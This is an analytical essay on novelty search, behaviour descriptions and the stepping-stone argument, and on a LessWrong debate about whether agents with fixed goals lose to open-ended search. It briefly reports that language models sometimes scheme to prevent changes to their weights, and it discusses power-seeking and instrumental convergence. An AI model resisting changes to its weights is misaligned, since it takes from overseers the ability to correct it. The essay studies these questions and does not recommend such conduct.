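Kistemaker and Whiteson studied how much the choice of behaviour description matters. They start from the idea that a candidate's value to a search depends on what its descendants may become. For each candidate, they consider the probability that a descendant will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations. A good behaviour description should treat two candidates as the same if their descendants have similar prospects, and as different if they don't.

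They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where a candidate is a point that starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one. With the point's position as its behaviour, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each cell and its mirror image counted as the same behaviour. Mirror-image cells are equally far from the goal, so the search lost nothing useful and had about half as many behaviours to explore. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations.

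Folding the grid along the other diagonal produces just as many behaviours, but it gives the goal corner the same description as the starting corner. Reaching the goal then counts as no more novel than staying at the start. With this description, only 6 of 70 runs found the goal within two million evaluations.

Irrelevant information can also make the search fail. When Kistemaker and Whiteson gave each candidate three extra points unrelated to the task and included them in the behaviour description, 29 of 70 runs failed. By contrast, the long behaviour descriptions in the hard maze did no harm. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest this is because a robot's positions along its path in that maze are closely correlated with its final position, so the longer description added little new information. In the medium maze the correlation was lower, and recording eight positions instead of one slowed the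 search.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, recording only the final position made the search substantially slower in a third maze, shaped like a star. They suspected that many robots were getting stuck in its narrow corridors, where very different controllers end in almost the same place. Final position may not be the best description of a robot's behavior, even when the task is to reach a particular place.

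They conclude that finding a good behaviour description may be as hard as solving the original problem. But choosing a description requires less knowledge than designing a good fitness function. The designer only has to know which features affect success, while rewarding progress also requires knowing how they affect it. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley knew that position mattered, but scoring positions by their closeness to the goal ranked them in the wrong order.

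*Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) shows the same dependence outside mazes. It compared how many distinct swarm behaviours novelty search and random sampling found. With features designed by hand for swarms, novelty search found between 18% and 32% more, depending on how the researchers grouped the behaviours. With features from ResNet18, an image-recognition network that had not been trained on swarms, random sampling always found more.

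Lehman and Stanley used their aim of getting a robot to the goal to decide which differences in behaviour were worth exploring, but this doesn't turn the guide into a criterion. A* also uses knowledge of the goal to estimate remaining distances, and its estimate is still only a guide. Changing the behaviour description from final position to left turns would change which robots the search found, but a robot would still have to reach the goal to count as a solution. Their use of the aim does weaken the claim that discovery went better because nobody was aiming at anything, since a designer with no interest in reaching the goal would have needed some other reason to choose final position.

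### What later tests and theory changed

Others have reproduced the basic result, though the margin has varied. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret did so in 2009 on the maze task with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his tests, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reran the comparison on the medium maze and two harder ones. Novelty search succeeded 50 times on the medium maze, about twice as fast as fitness-based search. It succeeded 23 times on the next maze, where fitness-based search never reached the goal. If every maze had the same number of runs, novelty search succeeded in at most 46% of runs on that second maze, well below the 39 of 40 that made the method famous. A newer method from the same study succeeded 35 times.

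In 2011 Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez scored candidates by (1 − ρ) × fitness + ρ × novelty, where ρ is now a weight between 0 and 1. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that reviews their work, weights between 0.4 and 0.9 did best. If that is right, a mix of fitness and novelty can work better than either alone.

Other work is less favorable to novelty search. *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020) compared an ordinary genetic algorithm with a hybrid of fitness and novelty at reducing the number of simulated cancer cells. The hybrid was often ahead in the first few generations, but the ordinary algorithm had better results after ten. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that objectives can solve deceptive problems without an explicit mechanism for keeping candidates diverse. So a poor result for one fitness function does not show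 that every guide built from the objective would fail.

Theory has helped explain when novelty search works. Doncieux and colleagues propose that, in the long run, it behaves like random sampling spread evenly over the behaviour space. Such sampling is hard to achieve directly, because a program can only choose controllers at random, and random controllers may nearly all do the same thing. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) suggests how novelty search spreads out. In a toy problem, the hard maze and a robotic arm, it favoured candidates whose offspring reached many different outcomes, while the other methods tested tended to concentrate on part of the space.

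If the proposal is right, a rough calculation shows why open walls are so damaging. Suppose a maze measures 100 by 100 units and any final position within five units of the goal counts as a solution. The target covers about 79 of 10,000 square units, so evenly spread sampling hits it about once in 127 tries. If robots can also roam an outside area that makes the whole space 100 times larger, a hit takes about 12,700 tries. A real search would need far more evaluations in both cases, since it takes time to spread out. Doncieux and colleagues describe a long-run tendency and checked it against one classic experiment, so their model doesn't prove how long a search takes.

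Quality-diversity algorithms, a related family of methods, keep the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved a bound on the running time of a simple one on strings of n bits. If the behaviour of a string is its number of ones, the time to find a string for every possible number grows no faster than n² log n, whatever the fitness function.

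This matters for deceptive problems like the three-bit function, where the best string is all ones but the fitness scores lead towards all zeros. Only one string has n ones, so an algorithm that finds a string for every number of ones must find the best one. For 100 bits, n² log n is about 46,000, ignoring a constant factor, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible strings. But the result depends entirely on how behaviour is described. If behaviour were only the first bit of the string, the algorithm could find both behaviours almost at once and still be far from the solution.

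*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to two standard classes of optimisation problem, including set cover (covering every item with as few sets as possible). It attributes the advantage over a plain evolutionary algorithm to searching for a varied set of good solutions. Quality-diversity algorithms use fitness to choose the best candidate of each kind, so the proofs support combining fitness with diversity and don't apply to novelty search alone. The paper also describes the theory of novelty search as preliminary.

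Some researchers have also questioned whether novelty search really lacks an objective. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that it improves the archive rather than individual candidates. A good archive covers the space, so that every point is near a stored one, and packs it efficiently, so that stored points aren't too close together. In experiments with a simplified version of novelty search, the archive eventually stopped reaching new areas, even though the space was unbounded.

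The experiments are less convincing than the argument. Wiegand measured distances between genomes instead of behaviours. He defined packing in terms of the smallest distance between two stored points but estimated it from the largest, which makes his test for convergence hard to interpret. The argument doesn't depend on these measurements, because the scoring and storage rules favour archives whose points are spread out.

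Whether that makes novelty a final criterion depends on the purpose of the search. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) separates pure novelty search, which aims to collect novel solutions, from novelty-augmented optimisation. A researcher who wants a varied set of test problems may judge the finished collection by how different its members are, so novelty both guides the search and helps to judge its results. In the maze, a run would have counted as a failure if every robot missed the goal, however varied the robots were.

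## How far the stepping-stone argument reaches

The novelty search experiments compared ways of guiding a search, and the researchers judged every run by the same standard. The stepping-stone argument generalises from those experiments, and from examples in biology and technology, to all ambitious objectives. Some readers then apply it to the agents that run searches and conclude that capable systems cannot keep fixed goals.

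### The argument in numbered premises

1. A search can reach an ambitious outcome only by way of stepping stones.
2. Those stepping stones often do not resemble the outcome.
3. A search guide that rewards resemblance to the outcome discards candidates that lack it.
4. Target-following uses such a guide, so it tends to discard stepping stones that the search needs.
5. Target-following therefore tends to fail when the outcome is ambitious.

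The first premise is close to true by definition, because Stanley and Lehman (2015), in their book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, call an objective ambitious if achieving it is "anything but certain". They exempt modest aims. For example, a manufacturer that wants to raise efficiency by 5% can set the target, measure progress and expect to succeed. In his notes on the book, Andy Matuschak puts the boundary at goals more than one stepping stone away.

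*[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* supports the second premise with the example of someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago. That person would probably not have started with vacuum tubes, which were essential to the first computers but came out of research on electricity and radio waves. The example is fair, though people choose such examples after the fact. Mechanical calculators are also part of the computer's history, and they did resemble computers. The premise is about what happens "often", and a few striking cases cannot show how often it happens.

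The mismatch matters more on longer routes. Suppose a guide keeps each stepping stone with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It keeps a route with one stepping stone 80% of the time, but it keeps all of a route with ten only about 11% of the time. If ten separate routes of that length lead to the outcome, it keeps at least one of them in full about 68% of the time. The argument is therefore strongest for outcomes that are many steps away and have few routes to them.

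The third premise depends on the rest of the search loop. A search that stores every candidate discards nothing, though a misleading guide can still slow it down, as in the six-cell maze. The premise also applies only to guides that reward resemblance to the goal. Someone who already knows a stepping stone, such as pushing inwards on a finger trap, can make the score reward it.

Given those limits, the conclusion follows as a claim about how a search guide tends to perform. It doesn't imply that some other guide will succeed, since an outcome may be too difficult for every available method.

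The stepping-stone argument counts against a final criterion only if we add a premise, such as "a standard that makes a poor search guide is also a poor standard for finished outcomes". The six-cell maze is a counterexample to that premise, because straight-line distance misled the greedy search but still correctly identified G as the place to reach. Two other premises are harder to dismiss. The inseparability premise is that an agent with a fixed final criterion must also use it as its search guide. The competition premise is that agents with fixed final criteria will lose out to agents or processes without them, whatever search guides they use.

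### What Lehman and Stanley wrote

Lehman and Stanley's central claim in their 2011 chapter is that ambitious objectives don't reveal the steps that lead to them. This claim concerns the guide, because it is about how to reach an objective. They also warn that searching for a fixed objective may limit what a search achieves. This is still a point about how to search, though the word "fixed" could suggest a broader one. When they advise readers to abandon their highest goals in order to achieve them, the goals must remain as standards, or nothing would count as achieving them. However, their claim that evolution and culture lack a final goal concerns whether those processes have a final criterion at all.

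The first chapter of the 2015 book mostly discusses the guide as well. Stanley and Lehman want to challenge the assumption that any worthy accomplishment is "best achieved by first setting it as an objective" and then pursuing it with conviction. They describe the usual method as choosing an objective, putting all one's energy into it and measuring progress. They call the measure a gradient, a clue to the right direction, and compare it to the children's game in which players call out "hotter" or "colder" to someone looking for hidden treasure. The publisher's description of the book also challenges the belief that greatness comes from "doggedly measuring improvement".

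One passage in the book covers both guiding a search and judging its result. The authors criticize scientists for refusing to fund an experiment merely because it sounds interesting and for demanding a hypothesis first. They acknowledge that a hypothesis gives people a clear outcome by which to judge success or failure later, as a final criterion does. They object to funders using it beforehand to decide which experiments may go ahead.

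The book also calls many objectives admirable and says the world would surely change for the better if people came close to achieving some of the ambitious ones. That judgment requires a ranking of outcomes. A few lines are harder to classify. The book promises a path to achievement "without the need for objectives", which taken literally would remove the final criterion too. It also says that objectives ignore "the value of following a path for its own uniqueness". Someone who values exploration for its own sake has added it to the final criterion, and an experiment about reaching the end of a maze can't show whether they should.

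The chapter's epigraph is Captain Ahab's remark in *Moby Dick* that "all my means are sane, my motive and my object mad." It is an odd choice, because most of the chapter is about the opposite case, a sensible goal pursued by the wrong means.

### The claim that coherent agents will lose

Ivan Vendrov asked on LessWrong, a forum much used by people who write about AI risk, whether instrumental convergence is "just plain false" (*Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*). His question also covered Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", the proposal that most highly capable systems would have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and gather resources. Vendrov wrote that if Lehman and Stanley are right, incoherent processes that search for novelty will reliably beat coherent agents that try to keep their goals stable.

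Coherence here is a technical term. It means that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is why the LessWrong discussion speaks of "VNM agents". The axioms concern gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if it finds them equally good.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
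- If it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks the axioms can be easy to exploit. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with B. It will pay a little to swap B for A, then pay again to swap A for C, and again to swap C for B. It ends up with B, as it started, but has made three payments. Vendrov calls this kind of exploitation Dutch booking.

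Vendrov's sentence combines coherence, goal stability and target-following, which can occur separately. The coherence axioms describe an agent's preferences at one time, so an agent could satisfy them with one utility function today and a different one tomorrow. Coherence therefore doesn't guarantee goal stability. An agent can also keep the same main goal for life while making inconsistent choices about gambles. Neither coherence nor goal stability requires target-following, the only one of the three properties that Lehman and Stanley's experiments tested.

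A second commenter on Vendrov's post made a related distinction, between having certain drives and being coherent. The commenter thought that competent entities commonly resist attempts on their lives, try to become smarter and want resources, but doubted that they become coherent. As a mind grows, the commenter argued, the world it faces grows too, and the mind may never settle on one direction. So even if coherent agents turned out to be rare, that would not refute instrumental convergence.

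### Seeking novelty without giving up coherence

The first commenter to answer Vendrov pointed out that pursuing novelty is compatible with the axioms, which don't restrict what an agent may care about. A lover of novelty may prefer X to Y on Monday and then, having visited X, prefer Y to X on Tuesday. These preferences are consistent if the agent ranks whole itineraries by the number of different places in them, because visiting X and then Y scores 2 and visiting X twice scores 1 on both days.

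This argument risks proving too much, because an observer can make almost any behaviour look coherent by describing outcomes in enough detail. Vendrov similarly remarked that people can recast nearly any successful algorithm as an approximation to ideal Bayesian reasoning. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* responds to this kind of worry by arguing that behaviour isn't coherent just because someone can rationalise it as coherent. Coherence constrains behaviour together with internal features such as preferences, so the traveller is coherent only if it really ranks itineraries that way. Some agents could, so novelty-seeking and coherence are compatible.

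The commenter also argued that seeking novelty is useful for almost any goal, because of the value of information. Suppose an agent wants as many doses of a medicine as possible and can use only one of two methods to make it. The familiar method yields 5 doses. An unfamiliar one yields 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none, so its expected yield is 3. Without further information, the agent should use the familiar method.

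Now suppose a trial would reveal whether the unfamiliar method works. The agent would use that method if the trial succeeded and the familiar one if it failed, for an expected yield of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 doses, which is 1.5 more than the familiar method alone. If the trial uses up one dose, the agent should still run it. Wanting more doses therefore gives the agent a reason to investigate the option that currently looks worse. The same calculation works for an agent that wants paperclips or prize money.

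Peterson (2021) lists many uses of curiosity in animals, including building better models of the world and escaping "local minima, or other deceptive outcomes". Peterson also reports that animals will prefer curiosity to extrinsic rewards, so curiosity may not always be just a means to something else for them.

The value of information doesn't justify every kind of novelty. If the unfamiliar method could yield at most 4 doses, no result of the trial would change the agent's choice, so the trial would be worthless. Novelty search would still reward trying the method, just as it rewarded robots for wandering outside the maze once two walls were gone. Calculating the value of information also requires an estimate such as the 0.3. Nobody in the year 1000 could have usefully estimated the chance that research on electricity would lead to a computer. A coherent agent has a reason to explore, but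 its estimates may be too poor for it to decide where or how much to explore.

### Agents that can plan their search

The commenter then replied that the algorithms Lehman and Stanley tested could not plan. An algorithm that only tries to raise its current score cannot work out that exploring now might bring a higher score later. The commenter had read only the abstract, but the description fits the fitness-based search, and novelty search didn't plan either. The experiments therefore compared two guides for searches that could not plan, and Vendrov agreed that they did not cover systems that can plan how to search.

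Accounts of the argument for general readers often include this restriction. kingcnut, in *Review Essay*, asks readers to imagine being trapped inside a robot in a maze, able to move it only by giving it one algorithm as a "binding dogma". If that algorithm follows a bad guide, they stay trapped. An agent that can notice it is stuck and try another approach may still escape.

How much planning helps depends on what the planner knows. A comment under *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* proposes using A* for the maze, given an appropriate heuristic. That works well with a map, but for an ambitious objective there may be no map and no way to judge which estimates are good, which is the situation the stepping-stone argument is about.

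But an agent can plan how to search without planning a route. If it knows its estimates are poor, it can set aside part of its budget for exploration without predicting what it will find. The commenter's example was Bayesian optimisation, in which a program builds a statistical model from the results so far. It then chooses the next test partly by how good each option is likely to be and partly by how uncertain the model is about it. The uncertainty is in the model that guides the search, and the program can still judge the tested options by their measured results.

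Vendrov accepted that Bayesian optimisation should win given unlimited computation, but doubted that evolution would favour such explicit planners when computation is scarce. The commenter agreed that Bayesian theory handles limited resources badly, and proposed using the Bayesian ideal as a standard for comparing whole search policies on both speed and the quality of their decisions. The aim was to find a policy that does well across many searches. This applies the same separation between guide and criterion to the choice of a search policy, since the chosen policy may be quick, crude and unlike the standard used to select it.

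Vendrov then asked what would follow if a novelty-oriented search over novelty-oriented search policies did better still. The answer depends on what "better" means.

### Adopting whichever method wins

If "better" means better by the agent's own final criterion, then, as the commenter had already pointed out, an argument that convinces people that incoherent search processes beat coherent ones should also convince a coherent agent to "harness" the incoherent ones.

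An agent can compare search methods by expected utility, as it compares any other actions, provided it accounts for the resources each search uses. Suppose it cares only about getting a robot to the end of the hard maze and has the resources for one run. Going by the published results, novelty search has about a 97.5% chance of success and fitness-based search about 7.5%. The agent should choose novelty search because it wants the robot to reach the end.

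The search method need not have coherent preferences, or any at all. A company that cares only about profit can pay chemists to follow their curiosity and still use expected profit to decide which of their compounds to sell. The same reasoning applies to random search, a tournament among rival programs, or any method invented later.

The argument holds only if the agent has access to the method, has good evidence that it works, and takes the method's drawbacks into account. The agent must also still be able to judge the results by its own criterion and act on that judgement. Under these conditions, the inseparability premise is false, because the agent uses one standard to guide the search and another to judge the results.

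A harder case would be a method that works only for agents that don't care about the outcome. An agent might then have to give up its goal to have the best chance of achieving it. The novelty search experiments provide no evidence of such a method, since Lehman and Stanley still cared which robots reached the goal.

### Competition between kinds of agent

"Better" can also mean better at surviving and spreading, and Vendrov took it this way when he objected that a lot depended on the word "harness." He argued that if incoherent search processes really are superior, coherent agents are not evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare alternative could spread even in a population where nearly every agent was coherent. In the long run, coherent agents would then do something more like "dissolving into" those processes than harnessing them.

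This replaces the inseparability premise with the competition premise. The calculation in favour of harnessing measures methods by the agent's own utility, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants or gains more resources. The best method by one standard may not be the best by the other. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal resources and use the same search methods. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a round, while the other spends a little on something it values and grows by 8%. After 100 rounds, the first has about six times as much as the second.

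A fixed final criterion can therefore be a handicap even when it doesn't harm the search. But the example also shows why the competition premise doesn't establish Vendrov's conclusion. The winner might be coherent, with growth as its fixed goal, in which case competition has favoured one fixed goal over another. The loser might also postpone its spending and grow by 10% until its position is safe. This would be harder for an agent that cares about what happens in the meantime, such as one that wants to prevent suffering now.

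"Dissolving into" may also describe a process inside a single agent. A search that an agent has set up could take over more and more of its decisions until the original criterion no longer affects anything. The agent would then lose the ability to judge the results and act on them, an ability the argument for harnessing assumes it has. Whether this would happen depends on how the agent is built, and the maze experiments provide no evidence about it.

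Vendrov also answered that coherence takes a lot of computation. He wrote that resistance to Dutch booking seems valuable, but that he would not devote limited computation to "getting six nines of reliability", meaning 99.9999%. He is right about perfect coherence, because an agent must in general cover about a billion possibilities to have consistent beliefs about every combination of 30 yes-or-no questions.

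Partial coherence can take much less computation than perfect coherence. A thousand options contain about 166 million groups of three in which preferences could be circular, but an agent that gives each option a single score needs only a thousand scores to rule out every circle. An agent can also keep a final criterion fixed without being perfectly coherent. The man whose sister has pneumonia can go on wanting to save her while making inconsistent bets about football. The amount of computation that coherence requires is a reason to expect capable agents to be somewhat incoherent, but it doesn't settle whether they will have lasting goals.

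As evidence, Vendrov noted that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, are easy to Dutch book. This shows that success doesn't require perfect coherence, but not that coherent agents would lose, because by his own account those organisms had no coherent agents to compete with. He also left open whether the pattern would change as intelligence increases.

When asked why scarce computation should favour long-term planners, the commenter did not argue that it would, and said this seemed to depend on the training objective. For example, a system trained to recognise images would probably not become a long-term planner. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes a compatible argument, defining search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best. People often expect training to produce programs that search, partly because such programs are compact. The post argues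 that this reason is much weaker in modern deep learning, where training can choose only among programs that each use a fixed amount of computation, and does not strongly favour short ones. If that is right, people should be less confident that training produces planners with explicit goals. But novelty search also evaluates many candidates, so the argument gives no particular reason to expect novelty-seekers instead.

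Observations of current AI systems don't settle the matter either. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up* notes that language models sometimes act a little like coherent agents with fixed goals, for example by scheming to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They might do this because almost any mind ends up this way once it is smart enough, or because they are imitating what people have written about such machines.

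*When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* reports that most coherent preference orderings give an agent reason to seek power, in the settings that certain theorems cover. Knowing that an agent is coherent therefore helps predict what it will probably do in those settings. The result doesn't show that coherent agents will arise or that they will beat other kinds.

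A direct test of the competition premise would have agents with a fixed final criterion compete against agents or processes without one. Both sides would have equal resources, and the agents with the fixed criterion could use any search method. Neither Vendrov nor his critics cite such a test. Target-following often fails, but without that evidence, the claim that agents with fixed goals will therefore lose is a conjecture. The success of novelty search adds little support to it, because agents with fixed goals can use novelty search too.

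### Why broad goals suit undirected search better than narrow ones

An agent that stops following its target can keep its values and still lose what Matuschak calls "any sense of control over the destination". The more destinations the agent would accept, the less this loss matters.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible behaviours, and each draw picks one at random, with equal chances and repeats allowed. This simplifies Doncieux and colleagues' proposal that novelty search eventually samples the behaviour space evenly. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the average number of draws needed is 1/p. An agent that accepts only one exact behaviour has p = 1/10,000 and needs 10,000 draws on average, while an agent that accepts any of 1,000 behaviours has p = 1/10 and needs 10.

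| | One exact target | Any of 1,000 acceptable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each draw | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average draws needed | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success within 100 draws | About 1% | Over 99.99% |

Avoiding repeats would help the agent with the exact target, but would only cut the average number of draws by about half, to roughly 5,000.

Suppose target-following would take 500 tries with either criterion. Undirected search is 50 times faster for the agent with the broad criterion and 20 times slower for the agent with the narrow one. If the target is so deceptive that target-following never succeeds, even the agent with the narrow criterion should switch to undirected search, but its search will still take a long time.

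Many final criteria rank outcomes instead of accepting or rejecting them. If an agent ranks all 10,000 behaviours and keeps the best of 100 draws, its choice will on average be better than about 99% of them. This is an excellent result if value declines gradually from the best outcome to the worst, but if nearly all the value belongs to the single best behaviour, the agent will probably get almost nothing.

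A criterion is broad, for this purpose, when a large share of behaviours satisfy it. Stanley and Lehman use the example of all possible images, of which a tiny proportion are masterpieces, more are recognisable, and the vast majority are random static. There may be an enormous number of masterpieces, but someone drawing images at random would still never find one. If 10²⁰ of 10³⁰ possibilities are acceptable, the average wait is ten billion draws. The share also depends on how behaviours are described, since a description that groups all the images of static together leaves fewer useless behaviours to try.

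Even an agent with a narrow final goal usually has some broad intermediate ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal to mean that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek it by default, at least if they are instrumentally rational. Many different discoveries could give an agent more money, knowledge or computing power. An agent that wants to cure a particular disease could therefore explore widely for useful tools, since many finds would help, and then aim more directly at the cure once it has a promising drug to refine.

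## Arguments aimed at fixed final values themselves

An agent can answer the stepping-stone argument by changing its search guide and keeping its final criterion, but other arguments against fixed goals remain. Some writers point out that the most inventive processes have no final goal, or argue that a fixed goal would end innovation. Others think that people find out what they want only while they search. These arguments pass the verdict test because they concern the standard for ranking finished outcomes, not just how a search finds them.

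### Innovation without a final goal

Lehman and Stanley observe that the most creative processes we know of have no final goal. Natural evolution has no final organism as its goal, and mathematics, art and technology are not directed at a final theory, masterpiece or machine. In each case, new things keep branching off from recent ones. If a final goal helped with this kind of discovery, we would expect at least some of the best examples to have one.

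One objection is that evolution does have a goal, which is reproduction. Lehman and Stanley answer that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so by that standard much of what we call progress was a step backwards. They suggest that innovation came mostly from organisms finding new ways to live. The comparison with single cells is a little unfair, since natural selection favours whichever variant leaves more descendants in its own surroundings, and elephants do not compete with bacteria for the same food. But a goal of reproduction still doesn't specify any particular kind of organism as the end result.

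These examples show that a process can innovate for a very long time without a final goal, but not that a final goal would have hindered it. To show that, we would have to compare similar processes with and without one, and there is only one history of life. The sample is also small. Mathematics, art and technology all come from a single species and borrow from one another, so they are hardly independent cases.

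A group can also lack a goal even though its members have goals. Lehman and Stanley themselves write that human discovery draws on many different and conflicting individual objectives. If each of a hundred mathematicians spends a lifetime on a different conjecture, the group has no final goal, but every member has kept a fixed one throughout. So the absence of a shared goal is not evidence that inventive individuals lack fixed goals.

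The argument is stronger against an agent that takes over the work of a whole civilisation. People with varied aims produce stepping stones to things they weren't trying to build, as the developers of vacuum tubes did for computers. If a single system with a single goal did all the research, both the variety of aims and these stepping stones might disappear.

An agent with fixed final values would still have a reason to preserve variety, because it needs stepping stones too. It could run research programmes on a thousand different questions and judge all the results by one standard. It would have no reason to keep results that matter only by other people's standards and lead to nothing it wants. Losing them could be terrible for those people, but it wouldn't make the agent less inventive.

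### Goals that end and standards that don't

Lehman and Stanley explain the lack of final goals with a dilemma. A search with a fixed goal eventually stops producing new things, either because the goal is deceptive and the search gets stuck before reaching it, or because the goal isn't very deceptive and the search reaches it.

The claim that a deceptive goal halts the search assumes that the search is guided by progress toward that goal. In the hard maze, novelty search, which rewards new behavior instead, regularly reached a goal that fitness-based search almost always missed.

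The claim that innovation stops at the goal assumes that the goal can be completed. "Find a vaccine for measles" can be. "More useful cures" is different, because whatever cures exist, someone could look for a safer one, a cheaper one or one for another disease. It is a standing standard, which ranks outcomes but which no outcome can complete. Such a standard can stay the same for centuries while the best outcome so far keeps changing.

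An agent with a fixed standard won't necessarily keep searching. Suppose it values its first cure at 1/2, its second at 1/4, its third at 1/8 and so on, and finding each one takes effort equivalent to 0.001 on the same scale. Each further cure would raise the total value, which never reaches 1. But the ninth cure adds about 0.002 and the tenth slightly less than 0.001, so the agent stops after nine. If every cure added 0.01, the agent would continue as long as it could find more with the same effort. Both standards are fixed, so whether the agent keeps searching depends here on how quickly further discoveries lose value.

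Stopping once a goal is complete isn't obviously a loss. A person who only wanted a robot to reach the end of a maze has no reason to continue after a robot does so. Anyone who would regret the end of innovation also values innovation, and can hold that value as firmly as the original goal.

Lehman and Stanley give their argument a narrow reading and a "more fundamental" one. On the narrow reading, people may sometimes reach their objectives more effectively by searching for something else. On the more fundamental reading, there may be a trade-off between pushing a search towards a specific, fairly modest objective and letting it discover many interesting things that nobody anticipated or even necessarily wanted.

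An experiment with 360 randomly generated mazes offers some support for the trade-off. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search, fitness-based search and random selection ten times each on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes and performed better on those with long routes. But when the shortest route was longer than 80 steps, no method reliably solved more than a few. They tentatively conclude that, beyond a certain complexity, pursuing a specific objective from a random starting point may be futile.

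If these arguments are right, a specific target is hard to reach whichever guide the search uses. That is a reason not to specify the discovery beforehand, but people can still decide beforehand how they will judge it. A fixed standard can be as broad as "more useful cures", which leaves room for a drug that nobody anticipated.

### Picbreeder and the attempt to repeat its discoveries

Lehman and Stanley's other example of innovation without a final goal is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked the ones they liked from 15 images, each drawn by a small neural network. The program then varied the networks behind the chosen images to make 15 new ones, and the user chose again. Users could publish their results for others to develop further, and they published 9,758 images between 2008 and about 2016, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle,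 Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026). *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues) presents this kind of interactive evolution as a natural choice when fitness is subjective or hard to express formally.

Users found images of skulls, butterflies and cars, but the earlier images that led to them mostly looked like something else. The ancestors of one skull resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People who arrived with a particular picture in mind often left frustrated.

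Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find such images again if given them as targets. They chose six images and replaced the human user with a program that scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target. They made 20 attempts at each image, with populations of 150 for up to 30,000 generations.

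| Target | Generations in the original discovery | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The scoring method succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simple pattern, leaving the program only five connection weights to adjust. They blame its failures elsewhere on rewarding resemblance to the target. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalised them even more. When a run did reproduce an image, its network was larger than the original network.

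The skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images, while each failed attempt to recreate it went through 4.5 million. This comparison understates the effort behind the skull because it leaves out everything users bred that did not lead to it. The researchers also chose the skull as a target only after someone had found it, which is like shuffling a pack of cards and then trying to shuffle it into the same order again.

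Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm found the skull only once. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images, and that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. So a new search without a target would probably miss the skull too.

In the experiment, resemblance to a fixed image became both the standard for success and the rule for choosing parents. The failures could therefore come from the guide alone, as they did in the hard maze.

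Later work on Picbreeder's images also suggests that the difficulty of reaching them comes from the search method. In their review of earlier research, Earle and colleagues report that evolution towards a single objective fails on these images, that adding quality diversity helps, and that gradient descent works well on a network whose structure is fixed in advance. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, so it pursues its target throughout the search. A program can evidently reach these images as targets if it uses a suitable search method.

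Earle and colleagues also replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models that could interpret images and text. The models chose pictures without an explicit objective. The researchers measured visual variety by picking 100 representative images from each archive and calculating the smallest distance within which every other image had a representative. A larger distance means a more varied archive.

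*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the project's web page, gives a variety score of 0.681 for the human archive and 0.614 for the AI models in their default setting. Random choices scored 0.612, so the models did hardly better than chance. Using 1,000 different personality descriptions for the models raised their score to 0.665. The search had no final goal, but it still got stuck on one subject in a run where the models could see more of their earlier steps. All the top-rated images in that run were lids of drinks cans, each with the maximum rating of 5.

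### Standards that form during the search

A Picbreeder user may have a steady taste that they cannot put into words but can apply as soon as they see an image. That would be a fixed final criterion, even though nobody could write it into a program. But Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, expects people's selection criteria to change during a search. For example, someone who set out to breed butterflies may find that they love spirals.

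Herbert Simon (1996), an economist and AI pioneer, made a similar argument about planning for whole societies in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a chapter on designs that keep evolving. According to *Designing the Evolving Artifact*, a reader's notes on that chapter, Simon held that final goals are "inconsistent with our limited ability to foretell or determine the future." For example, new experiences of music, painting or wine will almost certainly change the criteria by which people choose. Simon compared modifying a complex design while building it to painting in oil. He advised planners to leave their successors as many alternatives as possible and to avoid irreversible commitments.

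James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, likewise argued that people discover some of their goals by acting. He suggested treating goals as hypotheses that people may change with experience.

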